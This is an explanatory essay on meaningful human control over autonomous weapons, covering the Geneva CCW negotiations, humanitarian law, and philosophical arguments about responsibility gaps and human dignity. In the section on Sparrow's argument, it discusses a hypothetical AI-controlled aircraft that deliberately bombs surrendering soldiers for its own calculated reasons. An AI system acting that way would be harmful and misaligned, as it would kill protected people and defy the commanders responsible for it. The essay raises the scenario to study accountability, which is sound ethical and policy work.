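# Responsibility and human dignity as goals of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

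## What autonomous weapons are and why people ask for meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have used simple kinds for decades, such as shipboard guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. Newer designs put cameras and object-recognition software on drones, and some of these could hunt for people. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a wide scale (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

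Many governments, lawyers and campaigners want people to keep meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. This means that human involvement in the use of force must be informed and effective enough to count morally, not just a formality. One worry is that a machine may kill the wrong people. Two other worries would remain even if the machine made no more mistakes than a soldier. If a machine picks the victim, perhaps no one is responsible for a wrongful death. And killing a person without human judgement may violate human dignity, the worth or standing that every person has and that others must respect.

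### Which weapons count

Diplomats have worked on a definition of autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) argued over a "rolling text", a draft that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still meets this definition if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. For example, a commander might order a drone to attack any truck carrying a rocket launcher and leave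 the drone to select the particular truck.

A target profile turns the commander's description into a set of sensed features that an autonomous weapon treats as marking a target, such as a radar signature, a heat pattern or the outline of a person. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons and law, distinguishes these weapons from others by their use of such profiles. The people who plan the attack do not set a specific time and place for the use of force. The weapon uses force later, when its software matches sensor data to the profile, and the planners may never learn whom or what they have attacked.

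A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, however much of its flight is automatic, because a pilot in a distant control room picks the target and fires. The boundary is less firm for decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to approve, because approval can amount to no more than a click. The July 2024 Geneva draft also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". In *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), Article 36 welcomed this clause as a guard against loopholes. The December 2025 version has no such clause.

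The experts' final report, of September 2026, defines autonomous weapons by what they can do. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, In den Bosch explained that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, and that neither the designer's purpose nor the weapon's primary function matters. On that reading, a drone that could attack by itself is an autonomous weapon even while its operators use it in a mode that requires their approval. In den Bosch also distinguished a class of targets, within which the system itself finds the objects to attack, from a specific group that personnel have picked out, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon given a class of targets still meets the definition.

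The July 2024 draft excluded mines, but the organisation Article 36 pointed out that they meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, because a pressure plate is a sensor and the weight that triggers it is a crude target profile. Article 36 did not press for their inclusion, since a separate treaty already bans anti-personnel mines.

Military writers also sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for someone to authorise each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it, as with the shipboard guns. With humans out of the loop, nobody can step in. These categories are useful, but they describe only the person's position, not how well that person understands what the weapon will hit. A commander who has studied an empty stretch of sea before releasing a weapon there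 for ten minutes may be out of the loop, and may still understand this far better than an operator in the loop who approves strikes without looking.

### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflicts are fought, contains three rules that any attack must satisfy. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters gain it once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare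 civilians, and to cancel any attack that turns out to be unlawful.

All three depend on facts that change. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of this body of law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon launched at the bus while it carries soldiers may arrive after it has become a civilian object again. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, not least because some of those people will be wounded or trying to surrender.

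Treaties cannot foresee every weapon. Where no treaty rule applies, the Martens clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Lawyers disagree about whether it can forbid a weapon on its own or only guides the reading of other rules. It matters here because it gives moral objections some basis in law and protects combatants as well as civilians. The ICRC relied on its wording in 2016, when it asked states to limit autonomy in weapons both to comply with the law and to stay within what humanity and public conscience accept.

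### The phrase and its American rival

The organisation Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013, in a paper that criticised British policy on autonomous weapons and called for such control over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the reasoning in a 2016 briefing paper for the organisation. Almost everyone finds it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. But a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. The word "meaningful" distinguishes this kind of involvement from the kind that matters. It does not specify how much control is enough, and Article 36 offered the phrase as a starting point for negotiation.

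The timing helped, because in the same year the CCW's member states agreed on a first mandate to discuss the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Meetings began in 2014, and in 2017 states turned them into a formal expert group (US Congressional Research Service, 2025).

The United States already had its own formula. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012, requires designers to make autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept the phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023. The revised text, which the think tank CNAS (2023) reprinted with commentary, also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. An "operator" in the directive is always a person,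 as Sari (2026) points out, so the judgement it reserves to operators is human.

In Geneva in 2018, American officials defended the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" by arguing that no single level suits every weapon and setting. They also preferred "judgment" to "control" because a person can exercise judgement early, when testing a weapon or choosing where to release it, without being able to steer it afterwards. Supporters of meaningful human control reply that such a flexible standard may rule out very little. This objection has some merit, but "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", and both standards need a theory of what human involvement is for.

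The later Geneva texts refer to both judgment and control. The December 2025 draft uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and in September 2026 the experts agreed on "control and human judgment". Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia holds that each state should decide for itself on the forms of control. Neither phrase includes "meaningful", and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

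### Three reasons for control

The reason for human control that states accept most readily is compliance with the law. If only people can judge whether a man is surrendering, or whether expected civilian deaths are excessive, then keeping people involved prevents unlawful killing. This argument depends on what machines can do, and it would favor autonomous weapons if they could comply with the law better than people do. Russia told other delegations in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could make the effects of war less harmful. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution of 1 December 2025, presses states to act but also has a passage on new technologies that might protect civilians better in some circumstances.

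A weapon might break the law less often than soldiers do and still leave nobody who can rightly be blamed when it kills the wrong person. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, told the expert group in March 2026 that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. Article 36 adds that a court can fairly hold a user to account for what a weapon did only if the user was in a position to be responsible for it.

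The dignity objection concerns the person being attacked. Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot understand or respect the value of a human life because they are not alive, and that algorithms dehumanise people when they reduce them to data points. Article 36 likewise calls it an affront to human dignity to reduce people to objects for a weapon to sense. This objection does not depend on whether the weapon picked the right person. If the objection is sound, an autonomous weapon may wrong even an enemy soldier whom the law allows an army to kill.

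Control can relate to such goals in two ways. It might be a means to the goal, as a smoke alarm is a means to safety, and a better fire detector could replace the alarm. Or it might be part of the goal itself, as a person's own admission of fault is part of their apology. A letter from somebody else cannot replace that admission, even if it is better written.

What counts as evidence for human control depends on whether control is a means to a goal or part of the goal itself. If control is a means to fewer unlawful deaths, then experiments on how well operators catch mistakes bear directly on the case for it, and a machine that outperformed the operators would weaken that case. The ICRC's position paper (2026), however, treats context-specific human assessments as a requirement of humanitarian law itself, so an attack without them would fall short of the law whatever its results. Control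 can likewise be a means to responsibility or part of it. A log of who launched what helps investigators find a culprit, though other records might do as well. But if a person can deserve blame only for what they controlled, control is part of being responsible, and no record can make up for its absence. Similarly, if respect for a person's dignity consists partly in another person's having judged whether to kill them, neither better sensors nor an approval given without thinking can replace that judgment.

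### Four cases

Every account of control can be tested against the same four invented cases. In each case, the same man dies on the same farm track during an armed conflict.

- In the direct case, an operator watches him on a screen, judges him a fighter and fires.
- In the approval case, software nominates him and an operator approves the strike after 20 seconds.
- In the delegated case, a commander launches a drone that searches a set area for an hour and attacks anyone who fits a target profile. The man fits it.
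- In the mine case, he steps on a mine that soldiers laid a week earlier.

The weapon in the delegated case is autonomous under any of the definitions above. The mine also meets them, unless the drafters exclude it. The direct case involves an ordinary remotely piloted drone. The approval case falls outside the December 2025 definition because the operator intervenes before the strike. The September 2026 wording, which is based on capability, would cover it if the weapon could have struck without the operator's approval.

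Each case comes in two versions. In one, the man is a farmer carrying a long-handled tool. The operator or the software has mistaken him for a fighter, or he has matched the target profile for one, or, in the mine case, he has stepped on the mine. He was a civilian, and nobody had a right to attack him. His family can ask who is responsible for his death, both in the sense of who must answer for it and whether anyone deserves blame. In the direct case, the obvious candidate is the operator, who looked and misjudged, although an honest and reasonable mistake might be excused. It is harder to say what the commander in the delegated case did wrong if the drone was well tested, the area was well chosen and the farmer's outline happened to look like a fighter's.

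In the other version the man is a fighter. He is neither wounded nor surrendering, no civilian is near, and killing him breaks no rule on distinction, proportionality or precautions. Legally, at least, nobody has a wrongful death to answer for, so any remaining complaint must concern how he was killed. This version therefore tests the appeal to dignity. Someone who thinks that the drone wrongs him in the delegated case, but that the operator does not in the direct case, must explain the difference by the human judgement, since neither case involves an error. The mine kills with no human judgement about this man and with far less discrimination than the drone. Anyone who condemns the drone on grounds of dignity should therefore condemn the mine as well, or explain why not. The treaty ban on anti-personnel mines does not settle the question, because its supporters argued mainly from the harm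 that mines go on doing to civilians long after a war.

### Responsibility and dignity in the Geneva talks

Diplomats have treated the two goals very differently. The December 2025 draft devotes the last of its five parts to responsibility. Under it, states, warring parties and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command, and must have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may involve violations. They should also provide interfaces that people can understand, and train personnel in what the weapons can and cannot do.

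The word "dignity" does not occur in the draft. The closest it comes is repeating the Martens clause and mentioning "due regard for ethical considerations" in a measure on the chain of command. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported that In den Bosch had told observers that one aim of his revision was to separate legal from ethical obligations. The General Assembly's resolution also leaves out dignity. It stresses the importance of the human role in decisions about force "to ensure responsibility and accountability" and to keep states within international law, but refers to ethical perspectives only in general terms.

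Delegates know the argument about human dignity. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023) quotes a speaker at the 2021 talks who wanted specific rules so that the law would be observed "for the sake of the principle of humanity and human dignity".

In den Bosch circulated another rolling text on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report on 7 July. In its comments on the July draft, the ICRC listed the provisions it said states had to preserve, including requirements for human judgement and control and for predictable and explainable weapons. It listed none on dignity, and it regretted that the draft did not ban weapons that target people. Responsibility remained in the text through the final week. When a revised version appeared on 3 September, Armenia welcomed that it still included human responsibility and accountability, according to the transcript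 in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). When In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, he listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements but did not mention dignity, as the transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows. The report no longer referred to ethical considerations, and Panama told the same meeting that it regretted the loss. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes the weakening of the text to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

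This is weak evidence of what most governments believe. The CCW works by consensus, so one determined state can remove a phrase that a large majority would keep. The provisions on responsibility were also easier to accept, because a government can read them as restating duties it already has. Türkiye stated on record that it read the text's "must" clauses that way. Including dignity as a reason for control would suggest that a strike could satisfy every existing rule and still be wrong, and a state that wants no new limits has good reason to resist that.

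Meanwhile, support for a treaty grew. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Halfway through the convention's review conference in November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin. The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. States agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted treaty negotiations to start before the end of 2026.

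## What it means to be responsible for a death in war

Under the Geneva texts, people remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do, but "responsible" has several meanings. When the farmer's family ask who is responsible for his death, they may want to know who caused it, whose job it was to prevent it, who owes them an explanation, who deserves blame, who will face an inquiry or who will pay compensation. These questions can have different answers, and some may have no answer.

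### Six kinds of responsibility

People are causally responsible for a death if they helped bring it about. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a scientist who carries a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but we would not normally condemn her for them. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would deserve blame.

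Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The scientist must check her tubes for cracks and seal the room, whether or not anything goes wrong. Likewise, an officer who plans an attack must verify the target before anyone fires.

A person is answerable for a death if others can rightly ask them to justify it, and blameworthy if they were at fault for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by how the person can reply when asked. They can offer a justification, which denies that the conduct was wrong, or an excuse, which admits that it was wrong but gives a reason not to blame them, such as unavoidable ignorance. Someone who can offer neither is open to blame.

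A person can therefore be answerable but blameless. Kiener (2024) goes further, arguing that people can be answerable without any fault. His main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues reply that people in such roles had an earlier opportunity, because they could take precautions against that type of harm. They are writing about AI agents that handle tasks such as correspondence, but their reply applies at least as well to a commander, who chooses the area, time and weapon.

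If they are right, answerability is fairly easy to secure, though it may not satisfy the family. A faultless driver can give a complete answer and still leave the parents with nobody to resent. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that much of the debate about AI and responsibility depends on the older question of how much such feelings matter.

Accountability and liability to pay compensation depend on institutions. An accountable person must explain their conduct to a court, inquiry or other body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. A military court may call an officer to account and then acquit him, while a soldier who murders a prisoner is blameworthy even if his army never investigates. A government can compensate a family from a fund without finding that anyone did wrong.

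Blame usually presupposes causation, but when many people act together, it is difficult to show that any one of them caused the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes an example from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. The Allies sent far more bombers to Dresden than they needed to destroy the city, so each pilot could plausibly claim to have made no difference. Kutz would judge the pilots by their intention to take part in the raid. A similar problem arises when dozens of people write, test, approve and launch a weapon's software.

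### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an act only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. Suppose John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. He lacked control if someone forced his hand onto the button, and he lacked knowledge if he took it for a light switch. On a demanding view, John is to blame only if he knew what he was doing, that it was wrong (or what made it wrong), what might follow, and that he could have done something else.

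The operator in the direct case has full control over the shot, but he fails the knowledge condition when he fires because he believes he is killing a fighter. He deserves blame only if he is to blame for his ignorance, perhaps because he skipped a check or ignored a colleague's doubts. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this kind of earlier failure a "benighting act".

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that people are to blame for benighting acts only under the same conditions as for any other act. On this view, the operator is to blame for skipping the check only if he knew at the time that skipping it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing. This chain of blame can end only with someone who consciously did what they believed to be wrong. Such acts are probably rare, so the argument would excuse most of the people we ordinarily blame.

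Most philosophers reject that conclusion. Some think a person is to blame if they knew the act was wrong, even if the thought was not in their mind at the time. Others count laziness, arrogance or a lack of curiosity as a fault in itself, or hold that a person is to blame if they could and should have known better. On Zimmerman and Rosen's standard, nobody would be to blame for many of the deaths caused by careless soldiers with rifles. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons because they remove blame therefore needs a standard on which people can be blamed for ordinary carelessness.

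### Blame for earlier recklessness

People can also lose control through their own earlier choices. A man with epilepsy knows that he might have a seizure at the wheel, but he drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. He could not steer when the car hit her, but philosophers trace the blame back to his decision to drive, which he made while he was in control and knew the risk.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses this example to defend blaming a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. The commander cannot predict which targets it will attack, but he knows, or ought to know, that it might kill civilians, and he decides to use it after weighing that risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise hold in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for deploying an unpredictable system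 that unlawfully kills civilians.

These arguments show that losing control does not always remove blame. They prove less about the delegated case, because taking a risk is not always reckless. Almost any attack carries some risk to civilians, and the law permits many such attacks. The driver's case would also be different if his doctors had had good reason to declare him fit to drive. If the commander knew that farmers worked in the area with long-handled tools, and that the drone could not tell a tool from a rifle, then launching it was reckless and he is to blame for the farmer's death. If he instead had good evidence that the area was free of civilians and that the drone was reliable, there may be no earlier fault to trace the blame to, though he would still be answerable for the death.

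How much the commander had to foresee also matters. No commander could know that this farmer would be on the track at that minute. Some philosophers hold that people are to blame for a particular consequence only if they could foresee it, which would excuse nearly every commander in the delegated case. Others require only that the type of consequence was foreseeable. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, a teacher who does not prepare for class can be to blame for giving a wrong answer, even though she could not have foreseen the question. This second view is more plausible, and it requires only that the commander could foresee that the drone might mistake a civilian for a fighter. The type cannot be too broad, though, because everyone who goes to war can foresee that something bad will happen.

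Manuel Vargas objects that many attempts to trace blame to an earlier choice fail because the person did not know enough then either. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that a closer look at the knowledge condition makes the problem much less serious. The objection is stronger when blame is traced to an engineer who chose training images years before the strike than to a commander who launched the drone less than an hour before it.

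Two commanders may use drones equally recklessly, but by chance only one of the drones kills a farmer. Philosophers disagree about whether its commander deserves more blame than the other. If he does not, an army that investigates only after deaths will overlook people who are just as much at fault.

### Four responsibility gaps

The term "responsibility gap" usually refers to a harm that seems to call for blame even though no one meets the conditions for being blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a culpability gap and distinguish it from three other kinds of responsibility gap. Large bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning existed, but a gap can also arise when many people contribute to what a system does and its behaviour is hard to predict or understand, so each person has a legitimate excuse.

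To prevent a culpability gap, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would design the whole arrangement of people and machines so that at least one person understands what the system can and cannot do, knows their own moral role and is able to fulfil it. They call this condition tracing. A second condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts, and it draws attention to people further from an accident. When an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the operator on board. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also consider the company, which tested an unsafe system on public roads, and the state authorities, who let it do so to attract technology firms.

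In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to those who ask. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient. The operator in the approval case has the same problem if he can say only that the software nominated the man. The remedy is for users to understand how the system works and what part they play in the decision.

Public accountability gaps concern officials who must explain themselves to a public body. Software can move decisions from these officials to programmers, data analysts and private contractors, whose work is harder to scrutinise. In some American states, contractors could not or would not explain why software that allocated welfare benefits had failed. Officials therefore need to be able and willing to understand such systems and answer for them.

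An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when people do not recognise their duty to prevent it or cannot fulfil it. Soldiers with a new AI-based weapon may know the law and still break it because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Soldiers need training, time and a culture that supports them. Even if this gap is closed, the farmer may still die after everyone has done their duty, and then nobody is at fault.

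Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on any single remedy. Software that experts can explain months later may still have been unpredictable to the person who used it. Compensation without fault helps victims, but it does not establish who acted wrongly, and a rich company may simply pay. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) rejects the usual concept of a responsibility gap as defective and proposes two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

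### Who is responsible for the farmer's death

The six kinds of responsibility fall on different people in the four cases.

| Kind | Direct case | Approval case | Delegated case | Mine case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The operator who fired | The operator, and the people who built and supplied the software | The commander, and the people who built the drone and wrote its target profile | The soldiers who laid the mine, and whoever ordered it |
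| Role | The operator must verify the target | The operator must check the nomination; the commander must give him time to do so | The commander must choose a suitable area, hour and profile; the makers must test the drone | The commander must choose the site with care and protect civilians from the mine |
| Answerability | The operator, for judging this man a fighter | The operator, for approving; the commander, for the procedure | The commander, for launching the drone there and then | The commander, for mining the track |
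| Blameworthiness | The operator, if he was careless | The operator, if he could have checked and did not; the commander, if he made checking impossible | The commander, if the launch was reckless; the makers, if they hid a defect; perhaps nobody | The commander, if he should have expected civilians on the track; perhaps nobody |
| Accountability | The operator, if an inquiry takes up the case | The operator and commander, if records show what each of them saw and did | The commander and makers, if an inquiry can reach them | The unit, if records identify it |
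| Compensation | The state, if it has a scheme for such deaths | The same | The same, or the manufacturer if the drone was defective | The same, if anyone can tell whose mine it was |

If the demand that someone be responsible for a death means only that someone must have caused it, it rules out almost nothing, since even the mine case meets it. If it means that someone must have had a relevant duty, an army can meet it in advance by assigning duties, although an operator with 20 seconds and nothing to check a target against can hardly carry out a duty to check it. Accountability requires records and a body willing to use them, and whether a court could convict anyone also depends on rules about criminal intent. Compensation requires only someone who will pay, and the state may owe it even if no individual is guilty.

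Answerability requires more, because someone must have reasons to give. In the direct case, the operator can say what about this man led him to attack. The commander in the delegated case can explain why he launched the drone, but not why he chose to attack this man, because he never made that choice. The same is true of whoever ordered the mine laid. Both can offer the family a justification for the decision that put the farmer at risk, but that falls short if the family are entitled to a person's reasons for attacking him in particular, which neither can give.

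Blame is different again, because no army could sensibly guarantee that someone will deserve blame for a death. A rule that someone must be to blame for every mistaken killing could be met only if someone did wrong each time. A more reasonable rule is that a weapon should not give people excuses for deaths they could and should have prevented. Robert Sparrow's argument that autonomous weapons leave no one responsible is about blame. He has to show more than that no one may be to blame when an operator delegates the decision to kill to a weapon, since the same is true when an operator makes that decision directly and is reasonably mistaken.

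## The argument that autonomous weapons leave no one responsible

Sparrow's argument belongs to a debate that began with civilian machines. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody is responsible when a machine that has learned from experience does harm. Three years later Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons and inferred that armies should not use them.

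### Machines that learn

When a machine does harm, we usually hold its operator or its manufacturer responsible, and Matthias argues that the choice between them depends on who had control. An operating manual lists what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows the manual can predict the machine's behavior and act accordingly. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. In some cases nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay and it falls into a hole, nobody blames her and society bears the loss.

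Now suppose that the rover learns. It chooses its route using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and records of how hard each crossing was, and it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias makes the same point with a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its maker cannot remove them all without removing the learning. Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to be justly responsible. He thinks society cannot do without such machines, so he wants morality and law to deal with the gap rather than have society give the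 machines up.

Engineers can lose control of a learning machine in two ways. The first, which is hard to avoid in a weapon, is that a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so engineers discover its mistakes only by testing it. The second is that some machines keep learning in use, which makes earlier tests out of date. Miller (2025) points out that an army can prevent this by freezing the software before a mission. The drone in the delegated case would then run the same software that the testers examined, but it might still mistake a farmer's tool for a rifle for reasons that no engineer can reconstruct.

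### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine had reasons of a kind: perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge when the pilot is a machine.

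1. It is wrong to fight with a type of weapon if we typically cannot justly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. We cannot justly hold the commander responsible for it either.
4. We cannot hold the weapon itself responsible.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

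If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it out anyway takes on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a more natural candidate. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells may land off target, and he is responsible if one kills a bystander. Sparrow agrees that the commander would be responsible in the same way if autonomy meant only that a weapon is somewhat unpredictable. But armies want these weapons because they expect them to choose targets well, so he thinks autonomy must mean more than that. The commander's orders influence what the weapon does but do not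 determine it. If it really chooses its own targets, blaming the commander means blaming him for decisions he did not control.

Sparrow holds that we can blame a machine only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would owe the machine amends if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines to spare soldiers. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the victims, because nobody is responsible to them, or to an officer, who is punished for something beyond his control.

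This argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow says that the autonomous weapons of his day raised no new problem, because they were like other long-range weapons that can go astray. He is concerned with systems that form and revise something like beliefs and desires. The drone in the delegated case compares outlines with a profile that somebody else wrote, which makes it look more like artillery. If it is, Sparrow would hold the commander responsible for the farmer's death. Using the argument against such a drone requires showing that matching a profile amounts to choosing a target.

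The argument also applies beyond autonomous weapons. Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, though the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links would push armies to drop the requirement. But he adds that a version of the problem remains if the person depends on a computer's account of the situation. He describes a fighter pilot whose display marks aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. An operator who approves attacks is in the same position if he has only the software's proposed target to go on.

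### Responsibility as respect for the people killed

Sparrow gives two reasons why someone must be responsible for deaths in war. The practical reason is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the criminals, and armies would then fight with less restraint. The other is that we owe our enemies at least someone who accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, or who can be held responsible for it. Sparrow argues that we otherwise treat them "like vermin", and that their relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

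He draws on Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre*. Nagel held that anything we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be aimed at him as a subject, in a way he could recognise as directed at himself.

This is the main philosophical link between responsibility and dignity. If Sparrow is right, responsibility helps deter crimes, but it is also part of treating an enemy as a person. The requirement therefore protects enemy fighters as well as civilians. Even when killing a fighter is not wrong, someone should still be able to take responsibility for the decision. This view also explains why a weapon with a perfect record would not satisfy Sparrow.

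It is less clear what taking responsibility for the decision involves. Sparrow condemns anti-personnel mines partly because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for who gets killed. But he notes that we readily hold someone who uses a weapon of mass destruction responsible for every death it causes, since they could expect civilians to die. We could say the same of an officer who mines a farm track. If that kind of responsibility is enough for respect, mining the track passes Sparrow's test. Otherwise, respect requires more than a responsible person, perhaps someone who had this particular victim in mind.

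Sparrow rules out weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. He accepts that accidents happen, and that sometimes no one could justly be held responsible even when people do the fighting. An operator's honest mistake in the direct case is therefore not a counterexample to his argument.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reply that what counts as disrespect depends partly on custom. Nagel himself remarked that in our culture a punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury. Hardly anyone now thinks that artillery insults the soldiers it kills, and Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots too. This is a fair answer to the complaint that death by robot feels degrading. It is a weaker answer to Sparrow's objection that nobody may be responsible for the death, because getting used to that would not make anyone responsible.

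### Whether a weapon can decide anything

Several critics reject the idea that weapons make decisions. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Michael Robillard argues that there is no special responsibility gap, whether or not a weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense. If it is not an agent, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they should have foreseen the harm and could have acted otherwise. If none of them could have foreseen it, the death was an accident like any other equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, it is itself responsible in proportion to its autonomy, and we should worry about its rights before we send it to war. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, also deny that machines decide or act. In their view, machines only "execute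 processes" that follow from their programming or construction.

Sparrow argues that future weapons, like child soldiers, would be too autonomous for their actions to belong to someone else but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes decisions that the officer who sends him out does not fully control, but he does not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. If children really are in this intermediate position, Robillard's two options do not cover every case.

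Simpson and Müller grant that the region exists but deny that it excuses anyone in war. They give the example of two ten-year-old boys who murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in England in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, perhaps no one was fully responsible. But the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children, armed them and led them into massacres. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for those killings. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is almost competent to do it, just as it is to let a learner driver drive alone.

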